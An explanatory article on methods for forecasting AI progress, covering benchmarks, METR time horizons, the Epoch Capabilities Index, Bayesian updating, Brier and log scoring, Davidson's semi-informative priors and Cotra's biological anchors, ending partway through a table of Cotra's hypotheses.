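# Methods for forecasting AI progress timelines: priors, model revision and expert judgement

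## What is being forecast, by what methods, and how are forecasts scored?

AI forecasting tries to put dates, rates or probabilities on what artificial intelligence will be able to do. Governments, companies and researchers use the forecasts to decide how soon to prepare for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which most often means AI that matches humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) sort expert positions into camps whose dates run from the late 2020s to the 2050s or later. Their report for the research organisation RAND surveys other people's work, and language models drafted most of the text, so its figures carry less weight than the original sources. Forecasts differ partly because people disagree about AI, and partly because they use the same name for different things or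 use very different methods.

### The targets

Some forecasts predict scores by a certain date on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a marking scheme that AI researchers use to measure progress. A typical question, from Sarma and colleagues, is whether an AI system will score above 90% on MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, by 2025. Anyone can look up the answer on that date. Such questions resolve quickly and in large numbers, so they are good for building a track record. But they differ from what most people want to know, since developers can tune a system to a well-known test, and a test stops being useful once all the leading systems score near the top.

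A forecast can instead concern a rate of progress. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, worked inside the AI company Anthropic from August to October 2026. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks close to twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives the figure on Anthropic's own benchmark index as 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The ratio depends heavily on the base period, and METR warned that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Outsiders cannot recompute it because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A forecast of next year's rate must name the index, the company and the base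 period, and it can be scored only if someone publishes the data.

Most public attention goes to the arrival date of a milestone such as AGI, but forecasts differ in what they count as arrival. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, a review of forecasts from November 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz asks "Time until what?" and separates AI that can fully automate AI research from AI that can do all digital tasks. Sarma and colleagues distinguish the day a capability first exists in a laboratory from its wide deployment and from its visible effects on the economy. An engineer who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 could therefore both be right. The RAND survey is inconsistent in defining "high-level machine intelligence", a common term in expert surveys. It defines the term once as machines that outperform humans at every task and once as systems that do most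 professions as well as a typical human, which is a much lower standard. Changing only the wording of a survey question can move the median answer by decades.

### Time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index

Much of the recent work relies on two measures. One is METR's time horizon, which expresses an AI system's ability as a length of task. METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, it defines the task's length as the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. It then runs the AI system on the same tasks and fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve relating the chance of success to task length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success, and the 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it gives an 80% chance.

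METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the time horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an AI can work alone. A system's success rate also varies among tasks near its 50% horizon, rather than being 50% on each one. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at around a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

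Kwa, West, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, found that the time horizon of the best systems had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months. However, increasing the horizon by the same multiple may not always be equally difficult. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that for tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes, the time taken hardly predicts difficulty for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

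The measure itself also changes. In January METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a new set of tasks, and the new values mostly fell inside the old confidence intervals. By May METR was calling values above 16 hours unreliable because its tasks were too short. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's next update, came out on 20 November. It adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America.

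The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines 41 benchmarks into a single score per model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which estimates the capability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark together, using cases where several models took the same tests. Examiners use a similar method to compare pupils who sat different papers. Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Only differences between scores are meaningful, and at the index's launch a gain of five points matched roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. Epoch AI refits the whole index when new results arrive, which can change old scores, so a careful forecast of an ECI value specifies which edition will be used to score it.

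### The methods

One way to forecast is to build an explicit model with subjective inputs and revise it when events differ from its forecasts. The forecasters write down how they think progress works, put a probability distribution on each quantity they are unsure of, and compute a distribution of dates. When they revise the model, they may change its inputs or its structure. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose members wrote the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025, uses this method. It has published several revisions, including one in November 2026 after METR's report on Anthropic.

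Strict Bayesian updating leaves less freedom. The forecaster fixes a set of hypotheses in advance and gives each a prior, the probability it has before the evidence in question comes in. For each hypothesis there is also a likelihood: how probable the evidence would be if that hypothesis were true. Bayes' rule combines the two into a posterior, the probability after the evidence. For a hypothesis H and evidence E,

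P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E),

where P(H) is the prior, P(E | H) the likelihood, P(H | E) the posterior, and P(E) the overall probability of the evidence, averaged over all the hypotheses in proportion to their priors.

Suppose a forecaster considers two hypotheses: the time horizon of the best AI doubles every four months (prior 20%) or every seven (prior 80%). Six months later, the best horizon has grown at least 2.5-fold, a result the forecaster had judged 60% likely under the fast hypothesis and 15% likely under the slow one. The overall probability of the result, P(E), is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.15 × 0.8 = 0.24, so the posterior for fast growth is 0.12 / 0.24, or 50%. Because the result was four times as likely under the fast hypothesis as under the slow one, the odds of fast growth rose from 1:4 to 1:1. The procedure gives the forecaster no way to add a third doubling time afterwards if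 both look wrong.

The most common method is unstructured expert judgement, in which a knowledgeable person states a date or a probability without a written model, a set procedure or feedback on past accuracy. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) collected several such statements in November. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on OpenAI's board who was speaking for himself, saw a "reasonable chance" that the world was within six months of either a disaster that kills very large numbers of people or the overthrow of the government. Nobody can score this forecast, because "reasonable" could mean 5% or 40%.

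In practice people mix these methods. Tom Davidson, who in 2023 built an influential mathematical model of AI automating AI research, does so in *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026). He divides the feedback loop into stages, much as in a model, and then revises his view of each stage in words such as "much stronger than I thought". Mowshowitz starts from the AI Futures Project's forecast for the full automation of AI research in 2027 and lowers it by judgement to a little under 50%. When forecasters adjust a model's output in this way, the final figure is their all-things-considered forecast. If it later does well, readers can find out whether the model or the adjustment was responsible only if the forecaster published both numbers.

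### Calibration, sharpness and scores

A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply, so that about 20% of the events given a 20% chance happen. For forecasts of a quantity or a date, the corresponding check is interval coverage. If someone gives 80% intervals for many quantities, about 80% of the intervals should contain the true value. If only half do, the forecaster is overconfident.

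A forecast can be perfectly calibrated and still not be very useful. Where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but never distinguishes wet days from dry ones. Forecasts also need sharpness, meaning that they concentrate probability on a narrow range of outcomes. The review *Forecast combinations* (2022) explains that sharpness depends only on the forecast, whereas calibration depends on forecasts and outcomes together. A forecast of AGI "between March and June 2028" is very sharp whether or not it turns out right. Statisticians therefore aim for the sharpest forecasts that are still calibrated, a principle that *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation* (2024) traces to work from 2007 and earlier.

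Scoring rules combine both qualities in one number. For a yes-or-no event, the Brier loss is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The logarithmic loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. Lower is better for both losses, and both are strictly proper, which *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) takes to mean that no other forecast has a better expected score than the true probability distribution. Forecasters who want a good score therefore do best to report what they believe. The unsquared gap lacks this property, because somebody who believes 70% would minimise the expected loss by claiming 100%.

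Suppose forecaster A gives an event 10% and forecaster B gives it 25%. The losses are as follows.

| Forecast | Brier, event happens | Brier, it does not | Log, event happens | Log, it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 | 2.30 | 0.11 |
| B: 25% | 0.5625 | 0.0625 | 1.39 | 0.29 |

The event happens, and B has the lower loss on both scores. This does not show that B is well calibrated, or better calibrated than A, because the frequency of a single event can only be 0% or 100%, which matches neither forecast. If the true chance was 10%, A was exactly right but unlucky, and A's expected Brier loss was 0.09, against 0.1125 for B. If the true chance was 25%, B's expected loss was lower, at 0.1875 against 0.21 for A.

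The outcome is still some evidence for B. The log losses differ by 0.92, the natural logarithm of 2.5, because B gave the event 2.5 times the probability that A did. By Bayes' rule, an observer who at first thought A and B equally likely to have the right probability should now favour B by 2.5 to 1, a modest shift. Twenty such questions would not clearly show which is right either, since A's probability implies about two events and B's about five, and chance can easily add or remove a couple. With a hundred questions, the expected counts are 10 and 25, a difference that chance would rarely obscure if the outcomes were independent, but outcomes in AI are often correlated.

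The Brier and log scores differ most when an event happens that the forecaster had nearly ruled out. If the forecaster gave the event a 1% chance, the Brier penalty is 0.98, close to its maximum of 1, and the log penalty is 4.61. The log penalty has no maximum and is infinite if the forecaster gave the event a 0% chance. For a quantity such as a date, the log score uses the forecast's probability density at the true value.

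### Forecasts that have not resolved

Nobody has a track record of forecasting AGI itself because, as Sarma and colleagues point out, it is a one-time event that has not occurred. They add that good calibration on short-term, well-specified questions does not necessarily carry over to long-term, vague ones. But a forecast can still be partly scored before its question resolves.

A full distribution over arrival dates includes a probability that the milestone would have happened by now, and that part of the forecast can already be scored. AGI had not arrived by the end of 2025, so someone who in 2020 gave it a 40% chance of arriving by then has a Brier loss of 0.16, and someone who gave it 10% has a loss of 0.01. These scores are valid, but until the milestone arrives, forecasters who named the latest dates score best, and someone who said "never" has no loss at all. Checking the forecast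 every year does not provide several independent tests, because "not by 2023", "not by 2024" and "not by 2025" are overlapping observations of one event.

A model that yields a date for AGI usually also implies intermediate predictions, such as the time horizon of the best system next December, which can be scored sooner. A good score supports the part of the model that produced the prediction. It gives much less support to the step from that measure to the milestone, so a forecaster could be right about every benchmark and still be years off on the automation of research. Ramez Naam disputes this step in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026). He argues that in OpenAI's figures on its own research work, the time horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than either *AI 2027* or extrapolations of METR's trend would predict. He has little data from Anthropic,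 which has not released comparable figures. METR's November update shows a similar gap on a small scale. Newsroom America reports that METR asked AI models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful.

Many published forecasts give only a median, which is barely enough to score. A median of 2033 amounts to one probability, 50% by some point in that year. The Brier loss on a 50% forecast is 0.25 whether or not the event happens, so the outcome cannot affect the score. Once a milestone has arrived, one can measure how many years the median missed by, and *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) confirms that absolute error is a proper score for a median. Before arrival, one can calculate only a minimum error, and only for medians whose date has passed. Even after arrival, the error tests only the middle of the distribution. Two people with a median of 2033 might give 5% and 30%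 to arrival by the end of 2027, a large difference for anyone who has to plan, yet their scores would be identical. Telling them apart takes at least a few more points on each curve, recorded beforehand: the dates by which each forecaster gives the milestone a 10%, 25%, 75% and 90% chance.

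## How can a prior be built from the history of other technologies?

A probability distribution over AGI arrival dates needs a starting probability, which AI's own history cannot supply because AGI has never arrived. A forecaster can instead ignore how AI works and ask how long people usually take to achieve something comparable. Davidson (2021) did this at length in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, written for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. He defines AGI as one or more programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

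In "Semi-Informative Priors over AI Timelines" (2021), Tom Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College launched AI as a field. Each year this person learns only how many people work on AI, how much computing power they use, and that AGI has not arrived. Davidson asks what probability the person should give, in 2021, to AGI arriving by the end of 2036. The answer can serve as a prior because it leaves out what AI systems can do and what experts expect, which forecasters can add later. It does, however, already take account of 64 years without AGI.

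### Laplace's rule of succession

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, for someone who knows only that it has risen on each of the N days so far. He assumed that the sun has the same unknown probability of rising each day, and treated every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Bayes' rule then gives (N + 1)/(N + 2) for tomorrow. After three sunrises, this is 80%, while the share of past days on which the sun rose would give 100%, which is clearly too confident.

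For AGI, each year since 1956 is a trial that could have succeeded, and p is the yearly chance of success. If p were known, the chance of n failures in a row would be (1 − p)ⁿ. Averaging this over all values of p gives

P(n failures) = ∫₀¹ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/(n + 1).

The 64 failures up to the end of 2020 therefore had a prior probability of 1/65. AGI will still be missing at the end of 2036 only if the run reaches 80, which had a prior probability of 1/81. Given the first 64 failures, the chance of 16 more is (1/81)/(1/65) = 65/81. That leaves 1 − 65/81, or about 20%, for AGI by 2036. (The product of yearly chances that Davidson prints runs one year too far, but the rounded answer is the same.)

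He rejects this result because the same formula gives implausibly high probabilities for 1956. With n = 1 it gives 1/2, so the people at Dartmouth should have expected a 50% chance of AGI within a year and a 91% chance within ten. Anyone who knew that ambitious research projects usually take a long time would have put both figures far lower. The estimate for 2036 is also too high, since only the run of failures lowers the probability in this calculation. The same mistake underlies the rule of thumb that something which has lasted Y years will probably last about Y more. A month-old building will almost certainly stand for longer than another month, because most buildings do.

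The early forecasts also depend on the length chosen for each trial. The chance of AGI in the first decade is 83% with two-year trials and 99% with one-month trials. The forecast for 2036 barely changes, because after dozens of trials it depends almost entirely on the ratio of the 16 years ahead to the full 80 years.

Laplace's uniform prior is one of several "uninformative" priors, which statisticians use to express ignorance. Another, the Jeffreys prior, puts more belief on values of p close to 0 and 1, on the view that many events are nearly certain either to happen or not to happen. Like the uniform prior, it gives AGI a 50% chance in the first year, and it gives an 82% chance in the first ten. But its estimate falls faster with each year that passes without AGI. After 64 such years, the chance for the following year is 1/130, against 1/66 under the uniform prior, and the chance of AGI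 by 2036 is about 11% instead of 20%. Forecasters who want to express ignorance therefore still have to choose a prior, and the choice between these two changes the forecast by nearly a factor of two.

### The four inputs

Davidson replaces the uninformative prior with a family of "semi-informative priors", each defined by four inputs. Laplace's rule is the case where the first-trial probability is 1/2, there is one virtual success, trials start in 1956 and each trial lasts one year.

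The first-trial probability, written here as 1/N, is the chance that the first trial succeeds. It reflects how hard AGI looked before anyone tried to build it.

The number of virtual successes, v, controls how fast failures lower that chance. The name comes from a way of reading Laplace's formula: the forecaster reasons as if, before the first real trial, there had already been one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. A first-trial probability of 1/300 with one virtual success corresponds to one imaginary success and 299 imaginary failures. After n real failures, the chance that the next trial succeeds is

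1/(N + n/v).

If the first-trial probability is 1/100, then after fifty years of failure the yearly chance of AGI falls to 1/150 with one virtual success. With 0.1 virtual successes it falls to 1/600. Davidson finds that drop too large, because fifty failures are not very surprising when each year had a 1% chance. It would make sense for someone who had thought AGI must be either very easy or very hard. With ten virtual successes the chance falls only to 1/105, which would make sense for someone who already had many close precedents and was sure how hard the task was. Davidson prefers to use between 0.5 and 1 virtual successes.

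The regime start-time is the date before which failure is only weak evidence about the chance of later success. The trial definition specifies what counts as one attempt, which can be a year or some amount of research or computing.

With one virtual success the formulas are simple. The chance of n failures in a row is (N − 1)/(N − 1 + n), so after n failures the chance of success within the next m trials is

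1 − (N − 1 + n)/(N − 1 + n + m).

For a first-trial probability of 1/300 (N = 300), with 64 failed years and 16 to come, the formula gives 1 − 363/379, or about 4%. Setting N = 2 gives Laplace's 1 − 65/81. The formula also makes the first-trial probability easier to judge, since the chance of success reaches 50% after N − 1 trials. A first-trial probability of 1/300 means a 50% chance of AGI within 299 years of starting, and a 25% chance within the first hundred.

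The long run of failures matters much less here than under Laplace's rule. Without the 64 years of failure, the chance of AGI in the next 16 years would be 16/315, about 5.1%, so the failures lower it by less than one percentage point. With a first-trial probability of 1/100, they lower it more, from 13.9% to 8.9%. Davidson concludes that decades of failure cannot justify a probability well below 5% for AGI by 2036. Within this framework, a lower figure requires having believed, before research began, that AGI would probably take many hundreds or thousands of years.

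### Choosing the first-trial probability

Davidson uses the history of other technologies to set the first-trial probability. He lists several reference classes, groups of past cases that resemble AGI closely enough to supply a base rate, works out the first-trial probability each implies, and weighs them by relevance. Converting a base rate is easy with one virtual success. Suppose, to use his made-up numbers, that researchers solve 25% of hard computer science problems within 20 years of starting on them. Then 20/(N − 1 + 20) must equal 0.25, so N is 61.

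| Reference class | What he infers from it | First-trial probability | How informative he finds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Over 3% within 100 years as a minimum; 25% within 100 years as a cautious estimate; 50% within 50 years as an optimistic one | Above 1/3000; 1/300; 1/50 | Most |
| High-impact technologies that scientific fields were trying to build in 2020 | Of ten such technologies, fewer than 0.5 should arrive in ten years (stricter version: 0.25) | Below 1/100 (stricter: 1/300) | Weakly |
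| Technologies that transformed work and society | History contains about two such events | Below 1/130 | Somewhat |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | An open conjecture has about a 1 in 170 chance of a solution each year | 1/170 | Least |

He lists 11 achievements in the class he considers most relevant, drawn from fields such as physics, medicine and transport, with a median completion time of 75 years. Taken at face value, that median implies a first-trial probability of 1/76 and about a 10% chance of AGI by 2036. But a list of successes leaves out the projects that failed. He allows for this in his cautious estimate by giving AGI a 25% chance in its first century, which lowers the first-trial probability to 1/300 and the chance of AGI by 2036 to 4%. He sets the size of this correction by judgement.

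The high-impact technologies of 2020 serve as a check on the method. If similar reasoning about every ambitious project implied several world-changing inventions per decade, the first-trial probabilities would be too high. The class of past transformations helps quantify a common objection, that AGI would change the world too much to be realistic, because AGI cannot be more likely in a given year than a transformative invention of any kind. However, there have been very few developments on that scale, and possibly none. The data on mathematical conjectures, from the research group AI Impacts, are the best of the four classes, but proving a theorem is not much like building AGI.

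Davidson combines the classes without a formula. He puts the first-trial probability between 1/1000 and 1/100, with a best estimate of 1/300, "perhaps higher". Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), an illustrated guide to the framework, gives his best guess as 4%, but that is the resulting chance of AGI by 2036. A first-trial probability of 4% would raise the chance of AGI by 2036 to about 15%.

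Raising the first-trial probability from 1/1000 to 1/100 raises the forecast for 2036 from 1.5% to 8.9%. With yearly trials, the start date and the number of virtual successes matter much less. If the first-trial probability is 1/300, using 0.5 virtual successes lowers the forecast from 4.2% to 3.6%, and using ten raises it to 5.1%. Starting the count in 2000, roughly when a billion dollars could first buy computing power comparable to a brain's, gives 4.8%. Starting in 1650, when philosophers were trying to represent rational thought in symbols, gives 2.3%.

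One could even start the calculation in 5000 BC, arguing that people have always tried to automate their work. The forecast then drops to 0.22%, but only because the calculation gives a year in the Stone Age the same weight as a year in the twentieth century. Davidson corrects for this by weighting each year by population, economic growth or technological progress. The seven thousand years before 1956 then count as between 139 and 220 modern years, and the forecast returns to about 3%.

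### Counting research and computing instead of years

A calendar year is a crude measure of effort, since far more people work on AI now than in 1956. Davidson therefore also tries defining a trial as a 1% increase in the total researcher-years so far. He uses percentages because research has diminishing returns, and because nobody knows even the order of magnitude of the effort AGI will take. If each researcher-year were a trial, exponential growth in the field would concentrate most of the probability in a period of about 20 years.

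He sets the first-trial probability for this version so that it would give the same dates as the yearly version if AI research had grown at a typical rate. He uses 4.3% a year as the typical rate, which was the average growth in the effective number of US researchers from 1930 to 2014. He uses 11% for AI, based on the growth in peer-reviewed papers. A year of 11% growth contains about 2.5 times as many 1% steps as a year of 4.3% growth, so the 64 years of failure count as about 159 typical years and the 16 years to 2036 count as about 40. The chance of AGI by 2036 is then 40/(299 + 159 + 40), or 8%, twice the result for calendar years. Faster growth adds both past failures and future attempts, but the future attempts matter more because the first-trial probability is so low.

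In the third version, a trial is a 1% increase in the largest amount of computing power used to develop a single AI system. This requires an estimate of how much additional computing is equivalent to a given increase in research. OpenAI had found that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given score on ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, by a factor of 44 in seven years. That is about five and a half halvings, in a period when total research effort probably doubled once. Davidson therefore treats one doubling of researcher-years as equivalent to about five doublings of computing.

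He also has to forecast computing, and assumes that its price will fall a hundredfold between 2020 and 2036 and that the most expensive training run will by then cost either $100 million or $100 billion. The chance of AGI by 2036 is 7% if that run costs $100 million and 13% if it costs $100 billion. His central estimate for this version is 15%, which is higher because he also includes estimates based on the computing that brains and evolution have used. Some of those imply a late start date, which leaves most past failures out of the count.

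| Trial | Low | Central | High | High, with a late start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more computing in the largest system | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

The figures for AGI by 2036 in the right-hand column show that the choice of start date sometimes matters. A high first-trial probability makes past failures count heavily against AGI, and this effect is strongest when research and computing have grown fast. Starting around 2000 removes most of those failures but keeps the high first-trial probability.

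### The weighted mixture

Davidson gives each version a starting weight, then uses Bayes' rule to shift weight away from the versions under which AGI would probably have arrived by 2020. His central mixture starts with 30% on each of the three trial definitions and 10% on the possibility that AGI is impossible.

He first thought that shifting the weights was optional, then found that fixed weights lead to contradictions. Suppose a button either makes a sound on half of all presses or never makes one, and someone gives each possibility 50%. This person must think there is at least a 50% chance that the button stays silent forever. But with fixed weights, each press has a 25% chance of making a sound, so the chance of silence through three presses is 0.75³, or 42%. Silence forever cannot be more likely than silence for three presses. The contradiction disappears if each silent press raises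 the weight on the button never making a sound.

The possibility that AGI is impossible works like the dead button. Suppose it starts with a weight of 20%, and the other 80% goes to the yearly version with a first-trial probability of 1/300. Under that version, 64 failures had a probability of 299/363, or 82%, so they are only mild evidence for impossibility and raise its weight to 23%. Allowing for impossibility lowers the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4.2% to 3.2%. With a first-trial probability of 1/10, the same failures are much more surprising. They raise the weight on impossibility to 67%, and the chance of AGI by 2036 falls from 18% to 5.9%. Davidson finds such a large increase in the weight on impossibility implausible, and takes it as a strong reason to keep the first-trial probability below 1/20.

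The central mixture gives a probability of about 8% for AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100. The low-end estimate uses a first-trial probability of 1/1000, leaves out the computing version and assigns a 20% probability to AGI being impossible, which gives 1% by 2036 and 5% by 2100. The high-end estimate uses a first-trial probability of 1/100 and puts most of the weight on late start dates and on the research and computing versions, which gives 18% by 2036 and 35% by 2100.

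These probabilities are starting points, and Davidson names evidence that should change them. Expert surveys gave higher probabilities for the coming decades, so a forecaster who trusts them should raise the estimate. But the AI systems of 2020 were visibly far from AGI, which the isolated person could not know, and that is a reason to lower it. If one also rules out AGI before the end of 2025, Davidson's central figure for 2036 falls from 8.0% to 4.6%.

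### Objections to the trials

AI researchers build on earlier results, so their work is not a series of identical trials. AGI was surely less likely in 1957 than in 1970, yet the basic model gives the first year the highest chance. Davidson discusses this problem at greatest length in his reply to a review by the philosophers Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser. A simple fix is to start the count later, for example in 1966, after the field had had time to make some progress.

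A more thorough fix is to treat AGI as several independent achievements, all of them necessary and each with its own prior. To keep the comparison fair, he holds the chance of AGI within the first hundred years at 25%. With two achievements, each needs a first-trial probability of about 1/100, and the chance of AGI by 2036 rises from 4.2% to 5.4%. With a hundred achievements, it reaches 6.9%. The chance rises because extra requirements make success in the early decades very unlikely, so the later decades must make up the difference if the total for the century stays the same. He also simulates achievements that have to come in a fixed order. After about 50 years, the yearly chance of AGI in that model is within a factor of two of the yearly chance in the basic model.

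This agreement holds only if the forecaster has no idea how many achievements are still missing. Suppose they know that three are missing and that researchers have worked on each since 1956. Even under Laplace's generous rule, each has a 20% chance of arriving by 2036. If the three are independent, the chance of all of them arriving by then is 0.2³, or 0.8%. So a forecaster with a trustworthy list of missing achievements should probably not use the basic model. Davidson deliberately leaves out such lists because they rest on the kind of controversial assumptions about the state of AI research that his method is meant to avoid.

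In Appendix 12 of his report, he argues that the framework doesn't need the trials. With one virtual success, it is equivalent to a probability curve for the total effort that AGI will require. The chance that success comes at the nth unit of effort is roughly β/(β + n)², where β is N − 1. One can accept this curve without believing that research consists of trials. He also argues that, given the same initial view of AGI's difficulty, the same response to failure and the same growth in inputs, any reasonable curve would give an answer within a factor of two of his.

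To test part of this, he tried a curve in which failures never lower the yearly chance. With a starting chance of 1/300 a year, the probability of AGI by 2036 rises only from 4.2% to 5.2%. With 1/100, it rises from 8.9% to 15%, close to his limit. He accepts that the argument is not conclusive, and it does not apply to anyone with reason to single out a particular period. His curves have long tails and no end point, so they cannot represent the belief that AGI will probably come between 2050 and 2070 but not before or after. Someone who is confident that AGI will exist by a certain date, or by a certain amount of computing, needs a different kind of distribution.

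### Objections to the inputs

If the inputs affect the result more than the shape of the curve does, the more serious objection is that the first-trial probability is arbitrary. Davidson concedes that all his arguments for his choice of this probability are fairly weak, and that others could reasonably differ from his figures by at least a factor of three in either direction. For the yearly version, a factor of three gives a range from under 2% to about 9% by 2036.

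If trials are yearly from 1956 and there is one virtual success, the probability of AGI by 2036 cannot exceed about 20%, however high the first-trial probability. To get below 1%, a forecaster must have given AGI less than roughly a 6% chance of arriving in the first hundred years of effort. People can use the record of other fields to argue about that claim more easily than about a first-trial probability such as 1/1600. However, the inputs are too coarse to reflect small changes in the definition of AGI, and Davidson admits that his judgements might be the same for a slightly easier or harder milestone.

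A single probability also does not show how much knowledge it is based on. A fair coin and a coin of completely unknown bias both have a 50% chance of landing heads on the first toss. The number of virtual successes captures part of the difference. It is effectively infinite for the fair coin, so ten tails in a row change nothing. The unknown coin has one virtual success, so ten tails reduce its chance of heads to 1/12. But the number of virtual successes does not capture doubt about whether 1/300 or 1/1000 was the right starting value. Averaging the two values also leaves out that doubt, so the range of 1% to 18% is worth quoting alongside the central 8%.

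Forecasters can abuse reference classes by picking the ones that give the answer they want. Epoch AI says the choice makes "a really big difference" to the conclusions. Davidson says he chose his four classes because he could extract a constraint from each, not because they were the most relevant. His reviewers proposed others, including ancient ambitions such as immortality or cheap gold from lead, hard business problems, and the gap between the first idea of a technology and its realisation, as with flight from the ancient Greeks to the Wright brothers. He did not work out what these would imply, but the effect could be large. A class with a median of 2,000 years would give a 0.8% probability of AGI by 2036, compared with 10% for his own list of successes, which has a median of 75 years.

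He answers the worry that the same reasoning would make the philosopher's stone look likely. No serious scientific field is trying to make one, people tried for centuries without success, and most experts think it impossible, so each input would be much less favourable than for AGI. This answer works for alchemy but less well for an ambitious goal that a real field is pursuing, where his only safeguard is the rough upper bound from the technologies of 2020.

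Before the report was published, the economist Robin Hanson raised a problem with its presentation. His *Review of "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (Hanson, 2020) contrasts papers that state all their assumptions in the introduction with papers that make readers search for them. Choices that sound technical, such as the exchange rate between research and computing, can move the result by several percentage points. The published report lists its main inputs in a table near the start, and readers can replace them with their own in an online tool.

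Davidson also suggested applying the method to each technology that people in 1920 expected to be important in the twentieth century, to see whether its probabilities are well calibrated. This test would help assess most of the complaints above, but he left it as future work. The method that produced the 8% therefore has no calibration record, and the outcome in 2036 will be only one test of it.

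## How can a prior be built from the computing power AI might need?

Davidson's priors leave out how AI works. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Ajeya Cotra, 2020), a draft report also written at Open Philanthropy, builds a prior on the assumption that computing power is the main thing AI lacks. Cotra used brains and evolution as guides to estimate how much computing it would take to train "transformative AI" (TAI) with the methods of 2020, then estimated when a developer could afford that much. In AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), an interview about the report, she defines TAI as AI that makes the economy grow about ten times as fast, or roughly 30% a year instead of 3%.

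Cotra measured computing in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations. The largest training run of 2019, for DeepMind's StarCraft-playing system AlphaStar, used about 10²³ FLOP and cost around $1 million.

### The anchors

Three of Cotra's six hypotheses concern a neural network about as powerful as a human brain. She took the brain to perform about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and assumed that a transformative model would need ten times as much because the designs of 2020 were cruder. From the ratio of computing to parameters in existing networks, she inferred that the model would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. The cost of training it is then

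training FLOP = F × H × KPᵅ.

F is the FLOP the model performs per subjective second, or what would be one second for a person. P is the number of parameters, and KPᵅ is the number of training examples that a network of that size needs. Results from existing networks suggested an α of about 0.8. H is the effective horizon length, the subjective time each example takes.

The horizon, H, was Cotra's biggest source of uncertainty. A system that learns to predict the next word gets feedback on every word, so its horizon is about one second. But evolution gave people the ability to master new skills over months, and training a model to do the same might take examples that each last months. She also thought a shorter horizon might be enough, because people can reward a step that usually leads to a good result without waiting for the result, and skills learned on short tasks may carry over to long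 ones. OpenAI's system for the video game Dota learned with a horizon of about two minutes, although a game lasts about twenty.

Training would probably mix short and long examples, and their average length depends heavily on the mix. In one calculation, Cotra gives a fixed share of the examples to the shortest tasks, the same share of the remainder to the next shortest, and so on. The effective horizon is 15 minutes if that share is 80% and 4.4 years if it is 20%. She splits the possible horizons into three ranges, each covering a factor of 1,000, with medians of 32 seconds, 8.8 hours and about one year.

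The genome anchor keeps the brain-like computing and the long horizon, but reduces the number of parameters to 7.5 × 10⁸, the number of bytes in the human genome. The reasoning is that evolution searched among compact genomes, a much smaller space than all possible brains. Cotra was sceptical because, by the same logic, a model that could learn new video games as quickly as a person should have cost only about $2.25 million to train, and nobody had built one.

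For the lifetime anchor, she multiplied the brain's 10¹⁵ FLOP per second by the billion seconds (32 years) that a person takes to reach peak productivity, which gives 10²⁴ FLOP. She then multiplied this by a thousand, "somewhat arbitrarily", partly because existing systems needed far more experience than people do (AlphaStar had trained on 10,000 human lifetimes' worth).

The evolution anchor is an estimate of all the computation nervous systems have performed since the first neurons. Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ animals were alive at any time, each performing about 10⁴ FLOP per second, roughly the rate of a nematode worm. Over 10¹⁶ seconds of evolution, this adds up to about 10⁴¹ FLOP.

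| Hypothesis | Median training FLOP, 2020 methods | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
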